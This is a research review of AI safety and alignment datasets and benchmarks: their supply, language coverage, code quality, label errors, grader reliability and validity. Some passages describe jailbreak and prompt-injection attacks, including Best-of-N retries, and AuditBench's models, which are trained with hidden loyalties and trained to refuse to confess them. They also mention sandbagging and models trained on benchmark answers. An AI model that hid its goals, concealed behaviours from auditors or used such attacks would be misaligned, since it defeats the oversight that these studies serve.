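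Yet no laboratory clearly described collecting human data as a bottleneck it would go to great lengths to remove. Several used Surge AI, a company that provides workers and labelling tools, and were mostly satisfied. The researcher who would have paid triple hadn't yet tried it. Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, found working with human data somewhat painful, but thought this was mainly because people are slower and messier than code. OpenAI's researchers thought better quality would take more of their own time, whatever they paid. Some of the big laboratories were also building their own data teams.

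The two graduates thought that even if things went unusually well, they would have about ten staff after five years. They dropped the idea.

This is better evidence about demand than a wish list, but it comes from a small group of researchers who often knew one another's opinions of Surge. The graduates were also looking for something that could grow large, and a service that saved three laboratories a month of work each could be worth having but too small to interest them. They concluded that starting a new company was probably a poor way to provide skilled human feedback, but wrote that they hadn't disproved the idea that such feedback was important and neglected.

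They also turned down a paid project from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation. MIRI had offered up to $1.2 million for 100 long pieces of interactive fiction, annotated with the narrator's thoughts at each step. It hoped that such data would help train AI systems whose reasoning people could read and change. Each piece was to run to about 300,000 words, which the graduates estimated would take at least three months, although MIRI said it would probably accept shorter ones. The graduates' bigger doubt was about how anyone would use the finished dataset. Researchers had told them that designing a good dataset is surprisingly hard and usually requires a clear plan for using it. Although MIRI was ready to cover the full cost, the graduates weren't convinced that the work was worth doing.

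### Objections from readers

Some readers of the graduates' account thought the graduates had missed a gap. One said that Surge had plenty of programmers but, as far as they knew, no pool of medical experts. This matters for "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get good answers from a model on a subject it may know better than they do, and experts then judge the results. Another reader replied that businesses needed medical expertise too, but that it probably wouldn't help much with the core alignment problem. The first reader explained that medicine was only an example and that the experiments needed tasks few people can do or judge.

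If businesses also want doctors to label data, the market should eventually supply them, and alignment researchers can use the same suppliers. The market is less likely to supply experts whom only alignment researchers want. Either way, the reader described a service that one laboratory would buy for its own experiment.

Another reader suggested hiring workers from Surge or its competitor Scale AI and building reusable software to connect them with a model while it is learning. Labelling companies typically took a batch of work and returned the labels a few hours later, which is too slow for experiments where people must respond during training. The reader thought this was one reason why so few people used human feedback to train models, and why methods such as debate, where two models argue and a person judges, were hard to try. Training on human feedback has since become routine at large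 companies, but smaller groups may still need the software.

One reader who had considered starting a similar organisation was grateful for the account because people rarely publish their reasons for dropping an idea. The lack of such accounts affects all the evidence in this area, since a missing dataset may look like an unnoticed opportunity when several people have already looked into it and decided against it.

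### Data for one buyer and data for everyone

Holtman and 80,000 Hours thought alignment needed more good data, while the two graduates couldn't find enough customers for it. Both could be right if they were talking about different kinds of data.

The graduates were trying to find out what each laboratory would pay for its own use. That question suits data made to order, such as ratings of one laboratory's unreleased model, because nobody else has much use for the result, but it is the wrong one for a shared dataset. In the earlier example of ten research groups and a dataset of deceptive answers, every group would tell a seller that the dataset was too expensive. The seller would sensibly give up, even though the dataset was worth far more to the ten groups combined than it cost.

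The graduates' preferred way of funding the work had the same limitation. They thought donors should give money to alignment organisations, which could then buy the services they needed, because paying customers would choose more carefully than a foundation deciding what to give away. That makes sense for made-to-order data, but a bigger budget wouldn't give any one organisation a reason to buy the shared dataset alone.

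So researchers can want more data even when nobody wants to buy it. This may explain the disagreement, depending on what they asked for.

| What people wanted | Who would use it | What they had already |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable feedback for a laboratory's own experiments | That laboratory | Surge and other suppliers, or an in-house team |
| Experts in uncommon subjects | Each laboratory separately, though one supplier could serve several | Programmers were available, doctors much less so |
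| Software for experiments that need quick human responses | Many laboratories | Interfaces that research teams often built themselves |
| A stronger agent for evaluations | Many evaluators | A better agent in a framework that the start-up didn't want to use |
| Guidelines for making and checking datasets | Anyone who makes a dataset | Each team's own rules of thumb |

The distinction explains part of the conflict. Commercial suppliers served buyers of made-to-order data fairly well, while several requests for shared resources went unmet. But those requests were mostly for software and know-how. Few answers named a specific dataset that several groups would have used, so they are only weak evidence that shared datasets are scarce. Counting published datasets is a better way to find out what is missing.

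The distinction also doesn't explain some of the demand for made-to-order data. If a laboratory will pay triple for better feedback and still can't get it, the obstacle is a shortage of skilled people or the difficulty of managing them, not free-riding. A shared dataset would not always help either, because it may have been built for a slightly different question. The graduates' interviewees usually had to revise their instructions several times after seeing what workers produced, and they regarded this as part of the research.

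On the other hand, data collected for one project is sometimes useful to others. Narayanan, who helped make the emotion-detection dataset IEMOCAP, told Orr and Crawford that it had started as a by-product of a particular research project, and many others have since used it. Their interviewees also urged researchers to make the data they need and rely less on what is already online. If more laboratories did so, paying them to clean, document and release their data might be cheaper than commissioning shared datasets from scratch. Funders would also not have to guess in advance what would be useful, since at least one group would already have used the data.

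None of these studies measured under-supply directly, which would require describing the same dataset or tool to many groups and asking what each would pay for it, or how much time each loses without it. Fabian Degen, a master's student at Oxford, came closer in a 2026 survey of the open-source tools that AI safety researchers want. He asked respondents, among other things, what they kept having to write themselves and would rather import from a library, which features their current tools lacked, and which experiments they couldn't run because they didn't have the tools.

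Degen's form takes about five minutes and also asks about respondents' fields, experience and employers. His example of a useful tool is TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models, which he had helped to update. He wanted to give newcomers a list of projects that experienced researchers would value, and expected many respondents to ask for features in existing tools. The survey was due to close on 1 September 2026, and no results seem to have come out by early October. A long list of requests wouldn't prove much, because asking for a tool takes almost no effort, but if researchers at five laboratories report writing the same code, that would be good evidence that a shared version is missing.

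## Counts of published datasets: what exists and what is missing

One way to test Holtman's claim is to list the public datasets and look for gaps. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) did this in *SafetyPrompts* for safety datasets, the wider category that contains most alignment datasets. They found 144 published between June 2018 and December 2024.

The researchers started with 44 datasets they already knew about and put the list on a website in January 2024. When they advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, other people suggested 51 more. They then searched the references of the papers behind those 95 datasets, and of any further papers they found that way, which added another 49. They avoided keyword searches, which would have returned thousands of results and still missed relevant work that never uses the word "safety". Two of the researchers checked each candidate. The team still expected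 to have missed some datasets, and a search through social media and citations is probably worst at finding obscure ones.

A dataset qualified if anyone could download it from GitHub or Hugging Face and its text would work as a prompt for a language model. Röttger and colleagues defined safety broadly, to include social bias, toxic language, harmful advice, flattery, power-seeking, moral values and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. They left out images, audio, tests for code-writing models and tests of general ability. They also left out general-purpose preference data, so the total excludes some data that alignment researchers use.

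### Mostly tests, and mostly in English

Of the 144 datasets, nine appeared before 2021, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. About 25 existed when Holtman complained, probably in early 2022, and 14 of those measured social bias, such as gender stereotypes. More than four-fifths of the datasets have appeared since then.

Röttger, a co-author, kept the list going in *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, which had 149 entries on 4 April 2025.

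| Purpose | December 2024 | April 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of unsafe behaviour | 53 | 55 | HarmBench, on refusing harmful requests |
| Social bias | 33 | 35 | BBQ, on bias in answering questions |
| One specific risk | 25 | 26 | SycophancyEval, on flattering the user |
| Moral and social values | 23 | 23 | ETHICS, on common moral norms |
| Other uses | 10 | 10 | ToxicChat, for building content filters |

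Of the 144 datasets, 112 (78%) are intended only for testing models. Just six consist of good conversations that people put together specifically for training. In SaFeRDialogues, for example, a speaker says something unsafe and then takes criticism gracefully. The remaining 26 include some large datasets meant for both training and testing, so more than six could help train a model.

Even six datasets might be enough if they were good. Training on a dataset doesn't use it up, so a second, similar one adds little. The number of datasets is therefore a poor measure of supply.

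Most of the 144 datasets (113) are only in English, and ten are only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each, and the other 16 combine English with at least one more language. Of the 20 organisations that contributed most, 16 are American.

Universities and non-profit organisations made 69 of the datasets without a company's help. Companies made 30 on their own, and the two groups made 45 together. Academic credit for new datasets may partly explain the large academic share.

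Many of the new datasets draw on older ones, though. Of the 59 published in 2024, ten came wholly from older datasets and 24 came partly from them, whereas only ten of the 43 published in 2023 reused anything. Röttger and colleagues took this as a sign that the field was maturing, and reusing tested material does save work. But the number of wholly original datasets fell from 33 in 2023 to 25 in 2024, even as the total grew by more than a third. If a popular set of harmful questions has a blind spot, every dataset that borrows from it may have the same one.

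A dataset's size can also mislead. HolisticBias contains about 460,000 test cases, but they come from inserting roughly 600 descriptions of people into 26 sentence templates. About half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released in 2023 or 2024. Very few datasets came from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, so we may learn little from the tests about how a chatbot responds to someone who means no harm but is lonely or unwell.

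### Which tests developers use

To see who used these datasets, Röttger and colleagues took the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard of chat models in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, all by companies. They then read what each company had published about its release.

Thirteen of the 29 releases came with no safety results. Of the 16 with results, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed private data, and three of those, including Meta's Llama 3, used only such data. Only 14 open safety datasets appeared across all the releases, six of them in just one release. The most common was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. It appeared in eight releases, followed by BBQ in six.

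Companies reported using only about a tenth of the open datasets, but this doesn't necessarily mean there are too many. Some of the 144 came out after the models did, and academics use many that companies don't. Companies may also test models on open datasets without publishing anything about it.

The heavy use of private data fits the idea that laboratories make what they need and keep it. They may also have a legitimate reason, since keeping a test private keeps it out of other people's training data. Either way, outsiders can't compare the safety of two companies' models using results from tests that nobody else has seen.

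The companies also favoured old tests. The five open datasets they used most date from 2020 or 2022, although over two-thirds of the 144 came out in 2023 or later. Two of the five test whether a model produces toxic language when it completes a snippet of text. That made sense before chatbots but is little like how people use them now. Holtman had wanted researchers to retire benchmarks from which they no longer learned anything. Companies may keep the old ones to compare a new model with earlier models.

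Independent test collections also had little in common. Nine popular ones drew on 26 open safety datasets, and 17 of those appeared in only one collection. The field seems to have enough tests for harmful requests and social bias but too little agreement on which to use, and another hundred datasets could make that worse. Röttger and colleagues chose not to judge the quality of the 144 datasets, so their figures don't show which tests should become standard. Audits have found serious faults in some well-known tests.

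### Newer datasets and the language gap

Röttger added five datasets to the catalogue between December 2024 and April 2025, but he maintains it alone, so the small increase may reflect how much time he had. Other counts follow different rules. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, covers only 31 datasets because it leaves out any that deal with a single kind of risk. The difference between the catalogue's 149 datasets and the survey's 31 therefore does not indicate a loss of data.

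Several datasets from 2026 address the shortage in languages other than English. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains 5,717 prompts written in Kazakh in the style of questions from children and teenagers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused 28% of them. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) contains 2,951 prompts in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers and, as far as its makers knew, had no dedicated safety test before. *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) covers Thai, and its makers say that multilingual datasets often lack culturally specific examples. An earlier dataset covered some Thai topics but was not publicly available.

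*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers published up to June 2025 and found datasets in 111 languages. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, but only 8% included one with almost no digital text. Many teams had machine-translated English prompts, which is quick but carries over English speakers' assumptions about which questions are dangerous.

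A dataset that claims to cover 14 languages may cover some of them much better than others. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) therefore examined each language separately in 20 datasets that included Hausa, Swahili or French. They found machine translations from English that the makers had described as native writing, and the same texts under different dataset names. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content. A developer who counted only the datasets would think both languages were covered and could miss a Hausa speaker asking for help with suicidal thoughts.

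Such gaps may affect which faults developers fix. Onuoha and colleagues cite a study in which about 83% of Swahili attempts to get harmful answers from a 2023 model succeeded. By 2026, newer models resisted most attacks that used a single translated message, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues suspect developers fixed the problem that was easy to test for. That is plausible, but longer attacks may be harder to stop in any language, and better data might not have helped.

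Most of this work concerns tests, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found only a few papers on multilingual data for safety training. Some new English work continues the move away from data from real users. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), for instance, introduced a safety test in which language models wrote every prompt and answer. The paper notes that this protects privacy because the test uses no real conversations.

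### From preference pairs to planted flaws

Alignment researchers also need resources that a catalogue of safety prompts doesn't include, and the supply of these varies widely by type.

Open preference data have improved since Anthropic released its pairs in 2022. Some later datasets were labeled by GPT-4, which tends to prefer its own answers, and OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of the results. For others, researchers paid people to label the pairs and checked their work more carefully. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 samples that anyone, including companies, can use for free. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. Annotators for the science and coding questions needed a relevant degree or work experience.

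Nvidia, which can sell more chips when more people train models, paid for this dataset, and the contents fit that motive. Wang and colleagues removed prompts and answers that might be unsafe, including harmful or illegal content and stereotypes. The dataset therefore has plenty of data on what makes an answer helpful, but none intended to teach a model how to respond when someone asks for help with a crime.

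Tests of honesty and deception have had no such sponsor. Of the 26 datasets about one specific risk in the 2025 catalogue, at least six check whether a model refuses harmless requests, a fault that annoys paying customers, while three deal with truthfulness or flattery. This roughly fits the public-goods explanation, though the numbers are small and needless refusals are also much easier to define than deception. The balance may have shifted since. One list of technical alignment research from 2025 includes 13 publications on testing for deception and nine on sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. However, its compilers spent only about two hours on each topic, and many of the publications may have no reusable dataset.

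To test auditing methods, which look for hidden faults in a model, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Only a handful of such models existed before *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and resists admitting it.

The team started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained each behaviour into it in two ways. One version learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Another learned from 40,000 made-up documents that described a fictional model behaving that way. The team then used two methods to train each version not to confess, which gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

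An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. The same tool reached 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. A researcher with only document-trained models would have greatly overestimated the tool's reliability, so much of the collection's value comes from its variety.

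Anyone can use the models, training data and code from *AuditBench*, so it is some evidence against the prediction that nobody would supply resources on deception. But several of its makers work at Anthropic, which audits its own models and presumably wanted the collection for itself. The planted faults may also differ from those that arise by accident in ordinary training, the kind auditors ultimately need to catch.

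Real conversations are also available, but in less variety. WildChat-1M contains a million, and Wang and her co-authors drew some of their prompts from it. The dataset stops in April 2024, so it can't show how people use newer models.

The supply of data on moral judgement was better than Holtman's remarks suggest. By the end of 2021 there were six open datasets on moral or social norms, including ETHICS and two built from Scruples, a collection of 32,000 real-life anecdotes. Anyone training a reward function on moral judgements could start with these. Laws had received less attention. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), which was built to match real cases to the rules that govern them, reports that earlier datasets were either small or lacked real cases. People who publish a dataset have a reason to describe earlier ones as inadequate, and this applies to most claims that a new dataset fills a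 gap.

| Resource | Example | Open? | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues | Yes | Unsafe requests, which its makers removed |
| Honesty and deception tests | TruthfulQA and SycophancyEval | Yes | Deliberate deception, as opposed to common falsehoods and flattery |
| Models with known planted flaws | The 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes | Faults that arose without anyone planting them |
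| Naturalistic conversations | WildChat-1M | Yes | Conversations since April 2024 |
| Non-English data | *KZ-SafetyPrompts* | Released in 2026 | Data for training, and native writing on every kind of harm |
| Laws and moral judgement | ETHICS and Scruples | Yes | Real legal cases tied to rules, the aim of *OmniCompliance-100K* |

### Data that people have proposed

A gap in a table doesn't prove that anyone needs the missing data, and two proposals from about 2022 show how hard it can be to judge that need in advance.

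One proposal was for an alignment dataset about very capable models. Its author noted that people had labelled preference data with fairly weak models in mind. Those labels might teach a model not to be rude, but they include no examples of how it should behave if it could, for example, plan better than a government. The proposed dataset would describe situations in which an AI has some superhuman ability, list several possible actions and rank them from best to worst. It could also record the AI's thoughts, much as MIRI wanted for its interactive fiction.

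The author thought work should start at once, because producing the dataset could take quite a while and the need for it might become obvious too late. Anyone could help, but the work might be very boring, so the author suggested running it as a forum game in which some people would play the AI and others would decide what happened next.

A researcher at OpenAI who had worked on such datasets liked the idea but thought the plan was far too big. The researcher advised personally building a tiny version, then switching early to paid workers and expecting to rewrite their instructions several times. The researcher saw little reason to depend on volunteers because so much charitable money was available for alignment at the time. Models could write some of the examples, and sometimes a program that picks out suitable examples is as useful as more data. Small, clean tests of one well-defined behaviour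 would help academics and graduate students most.

The same researcher recommended collecting data that someone would use in research right away, not data for a vague future project. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, and it agrees with what the two graduates heard when they looked for customers. But a dataset about models that don't exist yet has no immediate users, so if everyone follows the advice, nobody will build it, even if it would later be very valuable. Starting small partly solves this, since a few dozen examples would show whether people can agree on the rankings.

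Another reader made the more basic objection that people pretending to be a superintelligent AI would still invent situations and answers unlike the real system's. Developers would have to hope that the model applied the lessons correctly in unfamiliar circumstances, and if it could, ordinary examples of ethical behaviour might be enough. On this view, the dataset is missing for a good reason. A small version could help settle the matter by testing whether training on the superhuman examples improves a model's choices in new situations more than training on ordinary ones.

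A second proposal was to record how alignment researchers work, so that future models could learn to do similar research. Published papers show results but leave out most of the false starts. Document edit histories and recordings of meetings, screens and keystrokes would preserve some of these. The author hoped this would speed up alignment research without equally helping people who make AI more powerful. As far as the author knew, no researchers in any field were collecting such records for this purpose.

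Keeping document histories would take researchers almost no effort, because the software already does it. Talking through the work aloud would take more time. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, estimated that it would add 10–20% to the length of a task. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. A model trained on the recordings could reveal a laboratory's secrets or imitate a researcher well enough to help someone manipulate that researcher. The author also worried about a culture in which people felt obliged to let others watch them all day. Researchers could keep their own recordings and choose who sees them, but the data would then be a club good at most, and a count of open datasets would exclude it however useful it became.

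Finished writing on alignment is already public. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* gathers papers, blog posts, forum discussions, book extracts and video material, with each item's title, authors, date and source. It probably descends from the collection that the organisers of the 2022 workflow survey released. StampyAI warns that the LessWrong posts overemphasise doom and existential risk, so a model trained on them could pick up the same slant.

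Volunteers maintain the dataset and describe it as unfinished, with parts still being cleaned. Hugging Face disabled the online preview because opening the dataset meant running the maintainers' own code. It suggested converting the files to a standard format, which is a small job but needs someone to do it.

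## Audits of published datasets and benchmarks: how often they are faulty

Röttger and colleagues counted safety datasets but did not judge their quality. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked whether the code that comes with safety benchmarks works. They searched for every benchmark published between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 November 2024 that dealt with one of three problems, and found 31. Thirteen were on hallucination, in which a model states made-up facts, and 12 were on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The other six were on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over a model that reads it.

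Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately followed each benchmark's instructions on a powerful server. They gave up on code that still failed after four hours, and the study kept the better of their two results. The testing took more than 220 hours of work.

Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) came with code that ran unmodified. Another nine had code that ran after the testers fixed something, and three had code that never ran. The other seven had no code to run, because their makers had released only data or nothing at all. When code failed, the reasons were usually mundane, such as mismatched library versions or references to files that didn't exist. Only five benchmarks (16%) had a flawless installation guide.

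These testers took about two hours on average to get a benchmark working and run it. If each group lost half an hour of that time to a fault that the benchmark's maker could have fixed in an eight-hour day, the total time lost would exceed the repair time once more than 16 groups had used the benchmark. Chu and colleagues didn't count how many groups met each fault, but a popular benchmark would easily be used by more than 16.

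Repairs can also make results harder to compare. OpenAI's Python library, which 21 of the 27 public code repositories used, replaced many of its commands in version 1.0. Four repositories used the old commands without naming the version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run those two. One tester rewrote the outdated commands by following OpenAI's guide, while the other added code to make the old ones work. Both fixes worked, but research groups that repair the code differently may be running slightly different tests under the same name. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the scores changed.

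Only two of the 31 benchmarks (6%) included ethical guidance with their code. JailbreakBench, a well-known repository that has none, holds 940 answers from successful jailbreaks in plain text, including phishing instructions. A warning would do little to stop someone who wanted those instructions, so missing guidance is weaker evidence of poor quality than broken code is.

### Better than other research code

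Chu and colleagues compared the benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three problems, which they took from four curated lists. About 87% of the benchmark papers had public repositories, against 44% of the others. On Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes and poor style, a randomly chosen benchmark would score higher than a randomly chosen comparison repository about 64% of the time. Benchmark makers also updated their code more often. The two groups' code didn't differ clearly in complexity or ease of maintenance.

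This result doesn't fit the public-goods explanation well. If researchers neglect work that mainly benefits other people, code written for others to use should be worse than code written for one paper's experiments, but it was slightly better. However, the testers tried to run only the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether 39% is low for the field.

Researchers get some reward for code that works. Benchmarks with runnable code gathered citations faster than those with no public code, whereas benchmarks whose code needed fixing had no clear advantage. Pylint scores and frequent updates made no measurable difference. The h-index of the best-known author, which measures how many widely cited papers that person has written, was a good predictor of how fast a benchmark gathered citations, with a correlation of 0.71. This may be because famous researchers make more useful benchmarks, and a citation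 doesn't prove that anyone ran the code.

Chu and colleagues blame academic incentives, because reviewers rarely assess code and the early-career researchers who lose time to bad code can't change what reviewers reward. Their citation results suggest a narrower cause, the lack of credit for maintenance.

They found no sign that code quality was improving, but only three of their benchmarks came from the second half of 2024. The sample is also nearly two years old. An AI coding agent could probably now fix a wrong file path or outdated command in minutes, although two agents might fix it differently, as the two testers did.

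### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can make a score wrong even when the code runs correctly. *CourtGuard* (2026) introduced a system that judges text against a written safety policy, and used it to check existing datasets. Three people reviewed each case where the system found a violation that the dataset's label had missed, and the label was changed only if all three agreed with the system. The paper reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, and 14.44% in ToxicChat.

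The reviewers judged labels against policies from OpenAI or MLCommons, an industry group, so these error rates may include labels that are correct under the dataset makers' own rules. The audit also looked only for harmful text labelled safe, so it would have missed safe text labelled harmful. And the reviewers were assessing the system's reasoning, which may have swayed them. Still, a content filter trained on these labels would learn to pass text that two widely used policies forbid.

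*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks and used a statistical method to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The share across all items is between those figures and depends on how many items the method flagged.

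Land traced some of the errors to older datasets whose labels later benchmark makers had copied unchanged. Not all seven benchmarks are about safety, but many safety datasets also borrow from older ones. Correcting a label in the original dataset doesn't correct it in the copies.

Careful checking before release can prevent some of this. *ATBench*, a benchmark of logs recording what AI agents did, started with examples and labels that software had generated and filtered. According to *ATBench* (2026), five computer-science graduate students then checked every log. They changed the overall verdict of safe or unsafe in only five logs, but made 165 corrections to more detailed labels on the unsafe logs, such as what had gone wrong and what harm could follow. The unchecked labels would have been good enough for a researcher who needed only the verdicts, but would have misled one studying causes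 in some cases. The checkers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, so an outsider might have found more errors.

### Unreliable graders

Many safety tests have no answer key. The model being tested writes a free-form response, and a second program, the grader, classifies it as harmful or not. A faulty grader can distort every score on the benchmark, even if all the questions are good.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated graders with the majority verdicts of human labellers on 596 answers from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the answers that the labellers considered harmful, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose chat models used as graders caught between 6% and 65%. Switching from the most sensitive of these chat models to the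 least could cut a chatbot's measured failure rate about tenfold, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

Dedicated classifiers can do much worse when someone is attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used several jailbreak methods to push four open models into answering 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automatic graders did only slightly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing.

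People labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful. This excluded nearly all plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the graders would look more accurate on a model's ordinary output. But the sample is well suited to checking whether reported jailbreaks were real, and here the graders' errors changed a conclusion. An attack called Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and retries up to 10,000 times, and researchers usually count it as successful if the grader flags even one answer. With that many attempts, the grader will wrongly flag some harmless answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the most effective attack but came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

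Combining several graders didn't solve the problem because they made the same mistakes, and on some requests almost all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. The team also released a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that graders handled best, but this raised average accuracy to only 70%. This selection also favours requests that are easy to grade, and the researchers suspect that subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

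Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar pattern without any attacks. The models used as graders recognised violent content fairly reliably but were unreliable on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Graders often disagreed about the same answer. A benchmark might therefore work well for threats but badly for financial advice, such as a chatbot telling a pensioner to put all her savings into one company's shares.

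### What the scores measure

A test can have correct labels and a good grader and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) looks for problems with validity by comparing how different tests rank the same models. If two tests both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other.

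Researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured and correlated the model rankings. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly.

One possible reason is that some of the tests are bad. Another is that a word such as "bias" covers several things. For example, a model could treat men and women alike and still stereotype immigrants. Desai and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations using correlations alone, and they chose the groups themselves. Either way, a developer shouldn't take a good score on one bias test as evidence that a model is unbiased in general.

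In one study, models' rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias test, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ asks questions about short passages, so a model that reads more carefully may get more of them right. A company that improved its model's reading comprehension could therefore mistake a higher BBQ score for a reduction in bias. The accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

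Other weaknesses come from how benchmark makers design their tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) check only for risks their makers specified in advance, for instance with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of known risks, and just two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The makers of only 72 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

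Most of the benchmarks (79%) also rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail, which leaves out how often people make each kind of request and how much harm a bad answer would do. Yu and colleagues show the effect of frequency with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model that refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in WildChat, the collection of real conversations. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests the model didn't refuse by how common those requests were, the result was about six times as high for hateful or toxic content as for self-harm.

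That calculation still leaves out severity, although one harmful answer to a suicidal person may matter more than six insults. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they chose.

General benchmarks for language models have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found weaknesses in construct validity in nearly every paper, although about half had discussed the subject. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which quotes the same review. The second figure is more telling, because a single weak area was enough to count a paper in the first. Without those statistics, a reader can't tell whether one model's two-point lead over another is real or due to chance. The review covered papers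 from leading conferences and excluded tests that companies had released without peer review.

### Errors in benchmarks with money behind them

Coding and mathematics tests attract far more commercial interest than most safety tests, and companies use them to advertise new models. If poor quality came mainly from neglect, coding and mathematics tests should be much better than safety tests.

SWE-bench Verified attempted to fix an earlier coding benchmark. Each problem gives a model a description of a bug in a real open-source program, and hidden tests check the model's repair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Scores then rose quickly before slowing, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark.

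According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could repair the program correctly and still fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

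OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to that group. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Tests that reject correct answers are probably rarer among the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit, since o3 solved those consistently. But tests that accept wrong answers could be common there, because models pass them easily and people don't investigate successes.

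If none of the 82 faulty problems could be solved from its description, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%. Some models had also been trained on answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix from the problem's ID alone.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set was broken. Its reviewers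 didn't look closely at the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true figure could be higher.

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone who had independently audited every task reported a lower figure, with 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lax. Without the tasks where lax tests were the main fault, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% from the agents and 25% from the engineers.

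Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. In 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, used AI to help recheck the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that this had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The total rose after human review, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set.

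| Benchmark | What reviewers examined closely | Faulty items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them | 82 | At least 16% |
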